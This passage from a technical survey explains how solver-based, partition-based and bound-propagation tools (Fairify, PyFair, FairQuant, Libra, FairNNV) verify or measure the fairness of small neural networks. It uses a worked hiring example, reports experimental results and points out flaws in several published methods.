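The 49 proofs add to the evidence that existing verifiers can certify fair networks as well as find violations. Seventeen networks were unfair even though their training data was fair.

The queries covered only part of the population, which makes them easier than the ones Z3 failed on. The time still rose steeply with network size. For COMPAS networks trained on fair data, it averaged 0.16 seconds with 40 hidden neurons, 70 seconds with 80 and 213 seconds with 120.

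DeepGemini can also estimate how much of a domain a network treats fairly by splitting any region in which it finds a violation and checking the parts. On COMPAS networks with five hidden layers, it proved an average of 51% of the domain fair within 30 minutes. Libra, an earlier tool that computes approximate bounds instead of solving exactly, reached 27%.

### Testing guided by constraints

A solver can also help a tester choose the next input. Huang and colleagues do this in PyFair with concolic testing, which runs a program on concrete values while recording the symbolic conditions that determined its path. In a ReLU network, these conditions specify which neurons were active and which label the network produced. PyFair then negates one condition, uses an SMT solver to find an input that satisfies the new set, and runs the network on that input.

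On the product network for hiring, the search could start with two applicants who each have a score of 5 and five years of experience. Both second neurons are active and both outputs are positive. If the tool keeps the other conditions but requires the man's output to be 0 or less, it gets the same linear system as in the first branch of the table. The solver might then return the pair with a score of 1 and three years of experience.

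In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues took 1,500 random people per network and, without using the product network, ran a guided search for a change to one sensitive feature that would flip the label. The search found violations in 23 of Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks. Fairify had found them in 19, but it had only 30 minutes per network, and with an hour it reached 22. The guided search took about ten hours on BM4 and more than 14 hours on each of the two networks where it found nothing.

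The comparison with random testing shows more clearly why constraint solving is worth the computation. For each network, Huang and colleagues also drew 100 random inputs from the dataset 100 times and changed the sensitive feature in each input. For BM1 to BM4, none of these changes flipped the label, but the guided search found a rare violation in each of the four networks.

To prove fairness on the product network, PyFair has to show that every unexplored path is impossible or harmless. On GC4, a small credit network, PyFair explored every branch in about half an hour, with age and sex as sensitive features, and found no violation, but Biswas and Rajan report violations for sex in two parts of that network's domain. If those violations are real, PyFair missed them, possibly because the solver's linear arithmetic cannot represent the final sigmoid exactly. Huang and colleagues call the GC4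 result inconclusive, and in their experiments on proving fairness they replace the sigmoid with a direct comparison against the threshold.

PyFair still found a counterexample pair in each of three income networks that earlier methods had retrained to reduce discrimination, taking four to seven hours per network. Retraining had cut the measured share of discriminatory inputs from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%.

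### Where exact solving stands

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the best general-purpose mixed-integer solvers are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. Even so, the survey reports that verifying a network as a single mixed-integer program is limited to networks with a few thousand ReLU neurons.

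All the top tools in recent editions of VNN-COMP, the main competition for neural network verifiers, now combine quick bounds on the outputs with splitting on individual neurons, which they do only where the bounds are too loose to decide. α-β-CROWN works this way and runs largely on graphics processors. It is still exact in that it always reaches a verdict given enough time. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, is closer to the SMT tradition. It searches over combinations of active and inactive neurons and uses linear programming and approximate bounds to discard most of them. No single method is best on all problems, and according to the survey, there is still a large gap between the networks that tools can fully verify and most of those in use.

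The networks in fairness studies are small by comparison. The largest of Biswas and Rajan's 25 has 318 neurons, so even its product network is well below the survey's limit. But that limit comes mostly from work on robustness. Robustness queries cover small regions, where most neurons are always active or always inactive and need no split. A fairness query covers the whole domain, where many more neurons are active for some inputs and inactive for others.

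The hiring network shows the same effect. For applicants with scores from 4 to 5 and four to five years of experience, the second neuron's sum lies between 0.6 and 1.2 for women and between 1.3 and 1.9 for men. Both ranges are positive, so the neuron is always active, only one branch remains, and one linear program per direction decides the query. Over the full domain, the same neuron is unstable in both copies, which is why there were four branches.

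## Dividing the domain and pruning the network

For experienced applicants with high scores, every neuron is always active, so the hiring query shrinks to a single branch. Biswas and Rajan built Fairify to exploit the opposite case, in which neurons stay inactive throughout a region. Fairify divides the domain into boxes, called partition cells. For each cell, it works out which neurons can never become active, deletes them and gives the smaller network to the solver Z3.

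*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced Libra, had already split the input space into independent parts and certified each one separately. But Libra does not return counterexamples, and it cannot check relaxed properties such as ε-fairness.

### Cutting the domain into cells

The user chooses a maximum size, MS. If a feature's range from l to u is wider than MS, Fairify cuts it into (u − l)/MS pieces, rounded up. A cell combines one piece of every feature, so the number of cells is the product of the number of pieces for each feature. With MS = 10, the Adult data has 16,000 cells, which is consistent with ten pieces each for age and weekly hours, five for native country and two for each of five other features. With MS = 100, German Credit has 201 cells, presumably because Fairify cuts only the loan amount, the one feature in that dataset with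 a range wider than 100.

For the hiring network, we can cut the scores into 1–3 and 4–5 and experience into 0–2 and 3–5 years. This gives four cells:

| Score | Experience | Pairs | Second neuron's sum, women | Second neuron's sum, men | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0–2 | 9 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.3 | SAT |
| 1–3 | 3–5 | 9 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.5 | SAT |
| 4–5 | 0–2 | 6 | −1.0 to 0 | −0.3 to 0.7 | UNSAT |
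| 4–5 | 3–5 | 6 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.9 | UNSAT |

If any cell is SAT, the network is unfair, because a counterexample pair in a cell is also a counterexample pair in the full domain. The network is proved fair only if every cell is UNSAT. If no cell is SAT but at least one is unknown, the query stays undecided. The hiring network has a SAT cell, so it is unfair, although the two UNSAT cells prove that it is fair to applicants with scores of 4 and 5.

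The cells are independent, so several computers can verify them in parallel. Fairify also shuffles the cells so that a run that ends early still covers different parts of the domain.

### Why a cell must contain every sensitive value

In each cell, the solver checks only pairs in which both people belong to that cell. If Fairify split the hiring domain by sex, each cell would contain only women or only men. No pair would meet the precondition, so every cell would be UNSAT and any network would pass.

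The rule for combining cells is safe if each cell contains all the sensitive values. The two people in a violating pair, (x, s) and (x, s′), have the same non-sensitive features, so they then fall in the same cell, and that cell's query has a solution. If every cell's query is UNSAT, no violating pair exists.

The problem is harder to notice when a sensitive feature has many values. Suppose age in years is sensitive and the domain is divided into ages 30–39 and 40–49. The solver compares people only within the same piece, so it never compares someone aged 39 with someone aged 40. A network that rejects everyone aged 40 or over would therefore pass in both pieces.

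Pieces that share an endpoint would avoid this. If the pieces are 30–40 and 40–50, UNSAT in both means that everyone gets the same label as an otherwise identical person aged 40, so any two people in this range who differ only in age get the same label. Another remedy is to add a query for each pair of pieces, with one person in each piece.

Algorithm 1, the published pseudocode for Fairify, does not split a feature that has a tolerance, because doing so could put similar people in different cells. It has no such exception for sensitive features, so the same problem can arise there. The pieces have no shared endpoints to prevent this, since Biswas and Rajan describe them as disjoint, and a cell they print has ages 80 to 89 and weekly hours 51 to 60. The pseudocode also contains a loop that never moves on to the next piece, so the working code must differ from it.

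The omission did not affect their main results. In the Adult data, race has five codes and sex has two, so both are too narrow to be split. In Fairify's bank and credit data, age has only two values, as Kim and colleagues note. But a query about age on the Adult data could go wrong, because the printed cell covers only one decade. For such a query, age must not be split.

### Removing neurons that stay inactive

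Each cell gets its own copy of the network. Fairify uses interval arithmetic to bound the sum in every neuron. The highest possible sum is

Σ (positive weight × upper bound) + Σ (negative weight × lower bound) + bias,

where the bounds are those of the values that feed into the neuron. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives the lowest possible sum.

Take a narrower hiring cell, with scores of 4 to 5 and no experience. The sum in the second neuron is −0.2x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.4x3, which is at most −0.8 + 0.7 + 0 = −0.1. The neuron is never active, so Fairify deletes it. The sum in the first neuron is at least 8, so that neuron is always active and its ReLU can go too. The result is a linear function,

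o = 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.24x3,

which is positive for everyone in the cell. The solver has no branches left to explore.

This pruning is exact. An inactive neuron outputs 0, which adds nothing to later sums, so the pruned network gives the same output as the original for every person in the cell. Proofs and counterexamples for the cell therefore also hold for the original network. Outside its cell, a pruned copy can be wrong. For a man with a score of 1 and three years of experience, the formula above gives 1.22, but the original network outputs −0.48.

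Each deletion removes a neuron from both copies in the product network, which divides the maximum number of branches by four. But a cell contains both sexes, so the bounds have to hold for both. In the third cell of the table, the second neuron is inactive for every woman but not for every man, so Fairify keeps it. A tool that pruned the two copies separately could delete it from the woman's copy.

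The bounds are a less reliable guide to which neurons can be active in deeper layers. Suppose two neurons always have the same output, between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other and then subtracts 0.5. Its sum is always −0.5, so it is never active. Interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as independent and gives a range of −1.5 to 0.5, so it cannot show that the neuron is always inactive.

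The published formulas also don't apply ReLU to a neuron's bounds before using them in the next layer, so a reimplementation needs to add this step. For example, if a neuron's sum lies between −3 and −1, its output is 0, but the formulas would use the range from −3 to −1 to compute the next layer's bounds. This could make an active neuron in that layer look inactive.

For each neuron that interval arithmetic leaves undecided, Fairify runs a small solver query, one layer at a time, to check whether the neuron's sum can ever be positive given the bounds on the previous layer. Biswas and Rajan write that these queries find more inactive neurons. This is surprising, because interval arithmetic already computes the exact maximum of a weighted sum under separate bounds on its inputs, so the queries as described can't find any more. The solver could find more if the query included the equations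 of earlier layers, which imply that the two neurons in the example are always equal. Perhaps the code gives the solver more information than the description suggests.

### Removing neurons that only seem inactive

If Z3 cannot decide a cell within 100 seconds, Fairify prunes the network further and gives Z3 another 100 seconds. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs to find neurons that are inactive every time. As a precaution, it removes only those whose recorded magnitudes are below the fifth percentile for the other neurons in the same layer.

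This heuristic pruning is not exact. By the rule of thumb for random samples, a neuron that is inactive in 1,000 runs could still be active for about 0.3% of inputs, and the network might discriminate in those cases. If the hiring network lost its second neuron, for example, it would accept everyone and be fair, although the original has six violations. Fairify would not delete that neuron over the whole domain, because it is active for 47 of the 60 applicants, but deleting a rarely active neuron can have the same effect on fewer people.

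A proof obtained this way covers only the pruned network, so Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy it instead of the original. They measured no loss of accuracy, but a change that affects very few people would hardly alter accuracy on a dataset.

Deployment is also complicated because each cell has its own pruned copy, so the developer would have to deploy every copy and send each applicant to the one for their cell. Two people who differ only in sensitive features reach the same copy, provided that the cells do not split those features. A counterexample from a heuristically pruned copy is easier to deal with, since running the original network on the pair shows whether it is real.

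### Results for 25 networks

Biswas and Rajan took 16 of their 25 networks from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and code, and the other nine from earlier research. Eight predict whether a bank's customers will respond to marketing, five predict credit risk and twelve predict income. Their accuracy ranges from 69% to 90%. The bank domain has 510 cells, the credit domain 201 and the income domain 16,000.

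Given 30 minutes per network, Fairify found counterexamples in 19 networks, left six undecided and proved none fair. When Kim and colleagues reran it with the same numbers of cells but changed some of the sensitive features, it again found counterexamples in 19.

Dividing the domain did not help Z3 until Fairify also pruned the network. The tighter ranges already imply that many neurons are inactive, but Z3 evidently did not derive this fast enough. Interval arithmetic identifies inactive neurons almost immediately, and the small solver queries on single neurons took no more than ten seconds for any network.

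A cell from AC3, an income network with 50 hidden neurons, shows the gain. It contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Exact pruning removed 86.27% of the neurons, which matches 44 out of 51 if the output neuron counts. That would leave six hidden neurons, and the product network would have at most 4,096 branches instead of about 10^30. Z3 found a counterexample pair in 21.47 seconds, two people aged 89 who work 59 hours a week. (This is the pair that appears to differ in sex, although the query was about race.)

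The table shows the cell results for seven of the networks:

| Network | Cells in domain | Cells checked | SAT | UNSAT | Unknown | Average share of neurons removed by exact pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM4 | 510 | 37 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 91% |
| BM6 | 510 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 76% |
| GC3 | 201 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 69% |
| GC4 | 201 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 63% |
| AC4 | 16,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 67% |
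| AC9 | 16,000 | 741 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 19% |
| AC11 | 16,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11% |

The number of neurons left after pruning matters more than the network's original size. BM4 has 300 hidden neurons, but fewer than 30 remain in an average cell. AC11 has only 40, of which about 36 remain, and Fairify could not decide any of its cells. Biswas and Rajan identify networks that are both deep and wide as the hard case, because pruning removes less from them.

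GC4 came closest to a proof of fairness, with 199 of its 201 cells UNSAT and the other two SAT. If Fairify had checked only 31 random cells of GC4, as many as it managed for GC1, it would have had about a 71% chance of missing both SAT cells and finding no violation.

The 30-minute time limit ruled out a proof of fairness for the income networks. To check 16,000 cells one after another in that time, Fairify would have needed to average 0.11 seconds per cell. Its fastest average on these networks was 2.44 seconds, for AC9, and at that rate the whole domain would take almost 11 hours. AC4, at about 242 seconds per cell, would take 45 days. The lack of a proof for any of these twelve networks is therefore little evidence of whether they are fair. Zhang and Sun later ran Fairify on other networks, with specially chosen initial weights, and it proved them fair over the entire domain.

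Heuristic pruning contributed little to the results. Across all 25 networks, Fairify checked 3,020 cells, of which 1,151 were SAT, 1,735 UNSAT and 134 unknown. It tried heuristic pruning in 182 cells and got a verdict in 48. Each of the 19 unfair networks has more SAT cells than heuristic verdicts, so at least one counterexample for each came from exact pruning alone. GC4 is one of these networks, so heuristic pruning cannot explain why PyFair found no violation in it.

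### Smaller cells and more time

Biswas and Rajan reran Fairify on the six undecided networks, doubling the time limits to one hour per network and 200 seconds per query. They also reduced the maximum piece size from 100 to 10 for the bank and credit networks and from 10 to 6 for the income networks. Fairify then found counterexamples in three more networks: BM8, AC4 and AC12.

AC4 benefited most from the smaller cells. In the first run, Fairify could not decide any of the eight cells it checked. With smaller cells, exact pruning removed an average of 92% of the neurons instead of 67%, and Fairify decided 19 of 24 cells, 15 of them SAT. For GC5, the share of neurons removed rose only from 59% to 60%, and the cell results did not change.

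The result for AC12 is less certain than the other two. It has three SAT cells and three heuristic verdicts, so all its counterexamples could belong to pruned versions of the network. But Huang and colleagues found a violation in the original AC12 network. They also found violations in AC7 and AC11, two of the three networks that remained undecided, but none in GC5 when only sex changed. Kim and colleagues found violations in GC5 for age.

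### Relaxed and targeted queries

The last experiments used smaller cells and an hour per network for two relaxed and two targeted queries on each dataset. In the relaxed queries, for example, age could differ by less than five years or marital status could differ freely. The targeted queries covered groups such as entrepreneurs with a personal loan, foreign workers who borrow for education and people aged 30 to 35. Another covered people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate but not a master's. These two degrees form a range if the education codes are alphabetical, because "bachelors" and "doctorate" are then neighbours.

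The targeted queries gave the same totals as the relaxed ones, with violations in 21 networks for the first query on each dataset and in 22 for the second. Fairify proved no network fair, and GC5, AC7 and AC11 remained undecided throughout. The targeted results are more informative because a network that fails the strict query must also fail a relaxed one, but it could still be fair within a small group. Most of these networks were unfair even within the targeted groups. For instance, all eight bank networks treated some entrepreneurs with personal loans differently because of their age.

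These runs also show the trade-off in choosing a cell size. For BM6, Fairify processed 13,855 cells in one of the targeted queries, at about 0.25 seconds per cell, compared with 1.36 seconds in the original experiment. Smaller cells are much faster to solve, but a proof of fairness has to cover all of them, and halving every cell along ten features would produce 1,024 times as many.

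## Bounding the outputs instead of solving exactly

Fairify uses interval arithmetic only to find inactive neurons, then uses Z3 to reach a verdict. But the bounds alone are sometimes enough to reach one. If they place every woman's output in a cell between 0.4 and 3.2, the network accepts all of the women. If the men's outputs are all positive too, the cell contains no counterexample pair, so there is no need to run Z3.

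Such a range is an over-approximation. It contains every output the network can produce in the cell, and perhaps some it cannot. The extra values may leave a cell undecided, but they cannot lead to a false proof. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and it avoids the search over branches that makes exact solving slow.

### Three ranges for the same applicants

One cell contains applicants to the hiring firm with scores from 4 to 5 and up to five years of experience. For women in this cell, the first neuron's sum lies between 8 and 16. The second neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1.2, so its output lies between 0 and 1.2. Since o = 0.2·h1 − h2, the lowest possible output is 0.2·8 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the highest is 0.2·16 − 0 = 3.2. The same steps for men give a range from −0.2 to 3.3. This range includes both signs, so plain intervals leave the cell undecided.

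The value −0.2 combines the lowest h1, which belongs to a man with no experience, with the highest h2, which belongs to a man with five years, so no man in the cell gets it.

FairQuant, the tool by Kim and colleagues, reduces the problem with symbolic intervals, which keep each neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible. The first neuron is always active, so for men h1 = 2x1 + 1.2x3 + 0.5 exactly. The second neuron is unstable. Its sum, z = −0.2x1 + 0.4x3 + 0.7, has a lower bound l of −0.3 and an upper bound u of 1.9, and ReLU is not linear on this range. FairQuant therefore encloses it between two parallel lines:

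u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The slope here is 1.9/2.2, or about 0.864. Using the upper line for h2 gives a lower bound on a man's output:

o ≥ 0.573x1 − 0.105x3 − 0.764.

This is smallest at a score of 4 and five years of experience, where it equals 1.0. The formula gives a tighter bound than plain intervals because a year of experience adds 0.24 to the output through the first neuron and subtracts some amount through the second. In the formula, these effects partly cancel before any numbers are substituted, whereas plain intervals use the worst case of each effect separately.

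| Method | Women's outputs | Men's outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.4 to 3.2 | −0.2 to 3.3 | Undecided |
| FairQuant's symbolic intervals | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.00 to 2.36 | Fair |
| Exact range | 1.60 to 2.60 | 1.00 to 2.28 | Fair |

FairQuant's ranges are still slightly too wide, but both are entirely positive, so the cell is fair. The cell contains 12 of the 30 pairs of whole-number applicants, so one computation for each sex has settled 40% of the domain.

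The approach also scales well with the number of sensitive values. For the five race codes in the Adult data, bounding needs five computations, one per value, while the product network needs ten queries.

### FairQuant's loop

FairQuant starts with the whole domain as a single box and repeats four steps:

1. Bound the outputs separately for each value of the sensitive feature.
2. If all the ranges are above 0 or all are below 0, mark the box as fair. If one sex's range is above 0 and the other's is below, mark it as unfair, because every pair in the box is then a violation.
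3. Add the share of the domain that the box covers to the fair or unfair total.
4. If the box is undecided, cut it in half along the most influential feature and repeat the steps for both halves.

Fairify, by contrast, fixes all its cells before it starts. FairQuant cuts only where the bounds fail, so large easy regions stay whole.

FairQuant chooses which feature to cut by multiplying the width of each feature's range by the largest effect that one unit of the feature can have on the output. In the hiring network, one point of interview score changes the output by 0.4 if the second neuron is inactive and by 0.6 if it is active. One year of experience changes it by 0.24 or −0.16. The products are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for scores and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so FairQuant cuts the range of scores. A poor choice would make the analysis slower but could not make a verdict wrong.

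The first computation, on the whole hiring domain, gives −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so no pair is decided. The first cut separates scores of 1 to 3 from scores of 4 and 5, which form the cell described above. The next cut splits off the applicants with a score of 3, who are another 20% of the domain and are also treated fairly. If the loop continued down to single pairs, it would certify 24 of the 30 and mark five as unfair. The pair with a score of 1 and no experience would stay undecided because the man's output is exactly 0. Leaving this pair undecided is safer than using Biswas and Rajan's condition, which misses it.

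The published formula measures a box by multiplying the differences between its upper and lower bounds, which gives 25% for the cell with scores of 4 and 5. The correct figure is 40%, so anyone who reimplements the loop should count the whole numbers in each range instead.

Two limits keep the loop from running too long. Once FairQuant has reached a box by halving the domain 15 times, it draws up to ten random people from the box and changes their sensitive feature. If any label changes, it records a counterexample and leaves the box undecided without cutting it further. It also gives up on any box that is still undecided after 20 halvings. The German Credit domain has 435 trillion individuals, so a box reached after 15 halvings contains about 13 billion on average, and a single counterexample leaves all of them undecided. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of the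 domain that the network treats fairly.

### Why some boxes always stay undecided

FairQuant marks a box as fair only if everyone in it, of either sex, gets the same label. Kim and colleagues criticise this requirement in robustness verifiers, but it is far less restrictive in FairQuant, which applies it to one box at a time.

Bounding the outputs can still leave part of a domain uncertified when the network is fair. Suppose the hiring firm sets both weights on sex to zero. The network then treats everyone as it used to treat women and accepts them if x1 > (4/15)x3. This network is fair, but FairQuant cannot certify any box that crosses the line x1 = (4/15)x3, because the box contains both accepted and rejected applicants. More cuts make these boxes smaller but never eliminate them. If the features are real numbers, FairQuant can certify 100% of a domain only if the network gives everyone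 in it the same label, because neighbouring certified boxes share an edge and so must share a label.

An exact solver does not have this difficulty with this network, because the two outputs are always equal and one cannot be positive while the other is not. Huang and colleagues proved two such networks fair. A bounding method could also succeed if it tracked the difference between the two runs instead of bounding each run separately. Athavale and colleagues do this for robustness.

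Bounds therefore work better than an exact solver when most people are far from the decision threshold and the user wants to know how much of the domain is fair. They are a poor choice for proving that a useful network never discriminates.

### FairQuant and Fairify on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks and seven new ones trained on the COMPAS data, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks and Fairify in 20. FairQuant finished 27 networks in less than 40 seconds each, and the slowest, AC-4, took about eight minutes. The share it certified ranged from 19% to 99.8%.

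| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify's certified share | FairQuant's certified share | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM-6 | 18 | 69.4% | 96.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| BM-4 | 300 | 3.7% | 87.0% | 71 seconds |
| GC-3 | 9 | 3.0% | 58.4% | 7 seconds |
| GC-5 | 124 | 0% | 99.8% | 1.2 seconds |
| AC-3 | 50 | 0% | 33.3% | 37 seconds |
| AC-5 | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 4 minutes |
| compas-7 | 10,000 | Out of memory | 97.6% | 101 seconds |

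The certified shares are not directly comparable, because Fairify answers a yes-or-no question for each cell and stops at the first counterexample. For GC-3, it found a counterexample in 194 of the 201 cells, but a single counterexample is evidence of almost nothing about everyone else in its cell. FairQuant also did better on the yes-or-no question, however. In GC-5, it found violations for age in about a second, while Fairify found none in half an hour.

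FairQuant finds counterexamples by random sampling and uses the bounds to avoid sampling boxes it has already certified. The number of counterexamples, up to 71,012 for AC-5, mainly reflects how many small boxes it sampled.

A network's size does not reliably predict its certified share. BM-4 has six times as many hidden neurons as AC-3, but FairQuant certified far more of its domain. A more likely explanation is how often the label changes across the domain. GC-4 and GC-5 have the highest certified shares, 99.7% and 99.8%, and accuracies of 71% and 69%. In the German Credit data, 70% of people are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate, and these two may give almost everyone the same label.

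The COMPAS results, which include the network with 10,000 neurons, are also less impressive than they look. FairQuant decided every input and found 1.8% to 2.7% of the domain unfair. For all seven networks, the unfair share equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625, so the domain apparently contains only 625 pairs. Running a network on all 1,250 people would give the same answer and should take only seconds, even for the largest network. The experiment shows that FairQuant can propagate bounds through a very large network, but not that the bounds would be tight enough to certify much of a large domain.

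### Libra: bounds first, then an exact map

Libra also begins with bounds, but uses them to find regions simple enough for exact analysis. *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021) describes an extended version.

In the forward phase, Libra bounds every neuron over a box and counts the unstable ones. If the count exceeds a chosen limit, Libra halves the box along a randomly chosen non-sensitive feature and tries again. If a box reaches a chosen minimum size and still has too many unstable neurons, Libra excludes it from the analysis. Libra never splits a sensitive feature, so the two people in a pair always stay in the same box.

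In the backward phase, Libra starts from each label and works back through the layers to compute exactly which inputs lead to it, considering both cases at every unstable neuron. These inputs form polyhedra, which are regions defined by linear inequalities. Libra then drops the sensitive feature and checks whether regions for different labels overlap. An overlap contains people whose label depends on the sensitive feature.

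The hiring network has only one unstable neuron, so Libra could analyse the whole domain at once. If s is the applicant's sex, the network accepts everyone with x1 > s + (4/15)x3 and rejects everyone else. Dropping s leaves two overlapping regions. For a given score and experience, the network accepts applicants of at least one sex if x1 > (4/15)x3, and it rejects applicants of at least one sex if x1 ≤ 1 + (4/15)x3. The regions overlap in exactly the strip of violations that we found by hand.

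Libra's map is exact, but it only estimates the unfair share of the domain. To save time, it draws a box around each violating region and measures the box. A single box around the hiring strip would cover a third of the domain, although the strip covers only 15.6%.

The extended version offers several ways to compute the forward bounds. Besides plain intervals, it has a symbolic method that replaces each unstable neuron's output with a new variable between 0 and its upper bound. DeepPoly bounds ReLU above by a sloping line and below by either 0 or z, whichever encloses the smaller area. Neurify uses parallel lines, as FairQuant does. The product combines the last three and exchanges bounds between them, so each neuron gets the tightest range that any of them found.

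Mazzucato and Urban tested these on five networks trained on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive feature. The table shows the average share of the domain that was simple enough for the exact phase when Libra allowed up to five unstable neurons:

| Neurons | Hidden layers | Plain intervals | Symbolic | DeepPoly | Neurify | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
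| 12 | 4 | 69.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 77.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 41.0% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 53.1% | 68.2% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.4% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 41.2% | 51.2% |
| 45 | 9 | 1.7% | 43.8% | 51.2% | 50.6% | 55.5% |

Plain intervals become almost useless for the two largest networks. More surprisingly, they do better than DeepPoly and Neurify on the network with 12 neurons. Mazzucato and Urban suggest that this happens because the sloping lines can fall below 0, although ReLU never does. In the hiring cell with scores of 4 and 5, the lower line for a woman with a score of 5 and no experience puts h2 at −0.55, when its true value is 0. This raises the upper bound on her output from 2.0 to 2.55. The symbolic method never puts ReLU's output below 0, but it discards how an unstable neuron depends on the inputs, and on the same cell it gives no better result than plain intervals.

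Covering the remaining regions takes much longer. For the network with 20 neurons, Libra reached 100% coverage in 6 hours and 43 minutes on four processors and in 1 hour and 12 minutes on 64. With plain intervals, the four-processor run took more than 19 hours. Libra estimated that about 5% of the domain was unfair. These runs began with strict limits and relaxed them only for boxes that needed it. When Mazzucato and Urban started with the final limits instead, Libra had not finished after six days.

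Libra's five networks have the same numbers of layers and neurons as AC-8 to AC-12 and may be the same networks. AC-10 corresponds to Libra's 20-neuron network. In five seconds, FairQuant certified 87.7% of the domain for AC-10 and left the rest undecided. This 87.7% is a lower bound, so it is consistent with Libra's estimate that the true share is about 95%.

For a network this small, Libra gives more information than a solver that stops at the first counterexample, because it finds every region in which the network is unfair. However, it takes hours to run, and the running time grows quickly with the number of unstable neurons.

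### Star sets and fairness around sampled people

Another exact method works only forwards. It describes a set of inputs as a star set, which consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far you can move along them. Applying a layer's weighted sums changes only the centre and the directions. At an unstable ReLU, the method splits the set into the part where the neuron is active and the part where it is not.

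For women in the hiring cell with scores of 4 and 5, the cut runs along the line x3 = x1/2. On the side with less experience, the second neuron is inactive and the output is 0.4x1 + 0.24x3. On the other side, the output is 0.6x1 − 0.16x3. Over both parts, the output ranges from 1.6 to 2.6, the exact range in the table above. N neurons can split a region into up to 2^N parts, so exact star sets work best on small regions where few neurons are unstable.

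In *FairNNV*, Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied star sets to regions around 100 random people from a dataset. Their first test, which they call counterfactual fairness, changes only the sensitive feature. The second also lets the numerical non-sensitive features vary by up to ε, between 0.02 and 0.1, which makes it a local version of ε-fairness. Their Verified Fairness score is the share of the 100 people for whom the network passes.

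With only the sensitive feature changed, the scores were 87% to 89% for three Adult networks, 74% to 77% for three German Credit networks and 84% to 89% for three bank networks. For each network, all 100 checks together took less than a second. This speed is unsurprising because the checks test local fairness, which can be decided without reachability analysis by running the network twice per person.

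The scores are also suspiciously close to the networks' accuracies, which are about 85%, 74% to 76%, and 89%. A tool would produce scores like these if it compared the network's label for each altered person with the correct label in the dataset, as robustness tests often do. But VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the tool's documentation, describes a comparison with the network's own original prediction, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

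The star sets matter in the second test, which represents each person as a region of inputs. Scores fell as ε grew, and the time to test 100 people rose from seconds to several minutes. For larger networks, VeriVITAL suggests approximate star sets. These enclose the output of an unstable ReLU instead of splitting the set, so they may leave some people undecided.

Tumlin and colleagues' most striking result is that adversarial debiasing improved every group measure they tried on the three Adult networks but generally lowered the networks' Verified Fairness scores. In this method, a second network is trained to predict a person's sex from the classifier's output, and training penalises the classifier when those predictions are correct. Disparate impact, the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, improved by 0.05 to 0.15, while accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage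 points.

Tumlin and colleagues suspect that debiasing works for people like those in the training data but fails in the sparse regions between them, and they conclude that group measures alone can mislead. That conclusion is sound, but the lower scores do not show that debiasing made the networks more sensitive to sex. In the second test, a person close to the decision threshold fails if a small change in working hours flips the label, even if the network never uses sex. Debiasing may simply have moved more people close to the threshold. Tumlin and colleagues do not report scores for the debiased networks with only sex changed, which would have distinguished these explanations. With 100 people, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about six points.

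Exact star sets are a good alternative to a solver for a region around one applicant, because they show every output the network can produce there. A score for 100 such regions still covers only a sample of the possible regions.

### Measuring the size of the unfair region

Star sets can also cover a whole domain if the network is small. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) used them to compute each group's acceptance region, the set of all non-sensitive feature values for which the network accepts a member of that group, and then compared the regions' volumes. Pushing sets through the layers requires the network's weights, although they write that the method requires only black-box access.

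Their simplest measure, the volumetric symmetric difference, is the volume of the region where the network accepts one group and not the other. For the hiring network, this is the area of the strip, 3.125 of 20 units. The measure requires no data about applicants, but it gives rare combinations of features the same weight as common ones.

The weighted symmetric difference therefore accounts for how common each combination is. It adds the share of women whom the network accepts but would reject as men to the share of men whom it accepts but would reject as women. The measure can miss discrimination if the groups have different qualifications. Suppose the men who apply to the hiring firm are spread evenly over the domain, while every woman has a score of at least 3. No woman is in the strip, so the first share is 0. The second is also 0 because the network never favours men. The measure is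 then 0, although the network rejects 15.6% of the men because of their sex.

A third measure, net preference, is meant to detect proxies. It applies one group's acceptance rule to both groups and compares how many in each would pass. (The printed formula applies each group's own rule, which contradicts the description.) In the same example, the rule for men accepts all the women and 83% of the men. This gap of 17 percentage points comes entirely from the two groups' different scores. Whether such a gap is unfair depends on whether the scores are a legitimate reason for the decision.

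Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues used the measures to compare training methods on networks with 24 or 32 hidden neurons. In the smaller networks, shuffling race in the COMPAS training data lowered the average weighted difference from 0.15 to 0.03, so race itself had little effect. Net preference fell only from 0.38 to 0.22, because the networks still relied on features that differ between the groups. An alternative method added copies of the records of people whose label had depended on race, changing the race but keeping the label. This lowered the weighted difference to 0.02 and net preference to 0.09.

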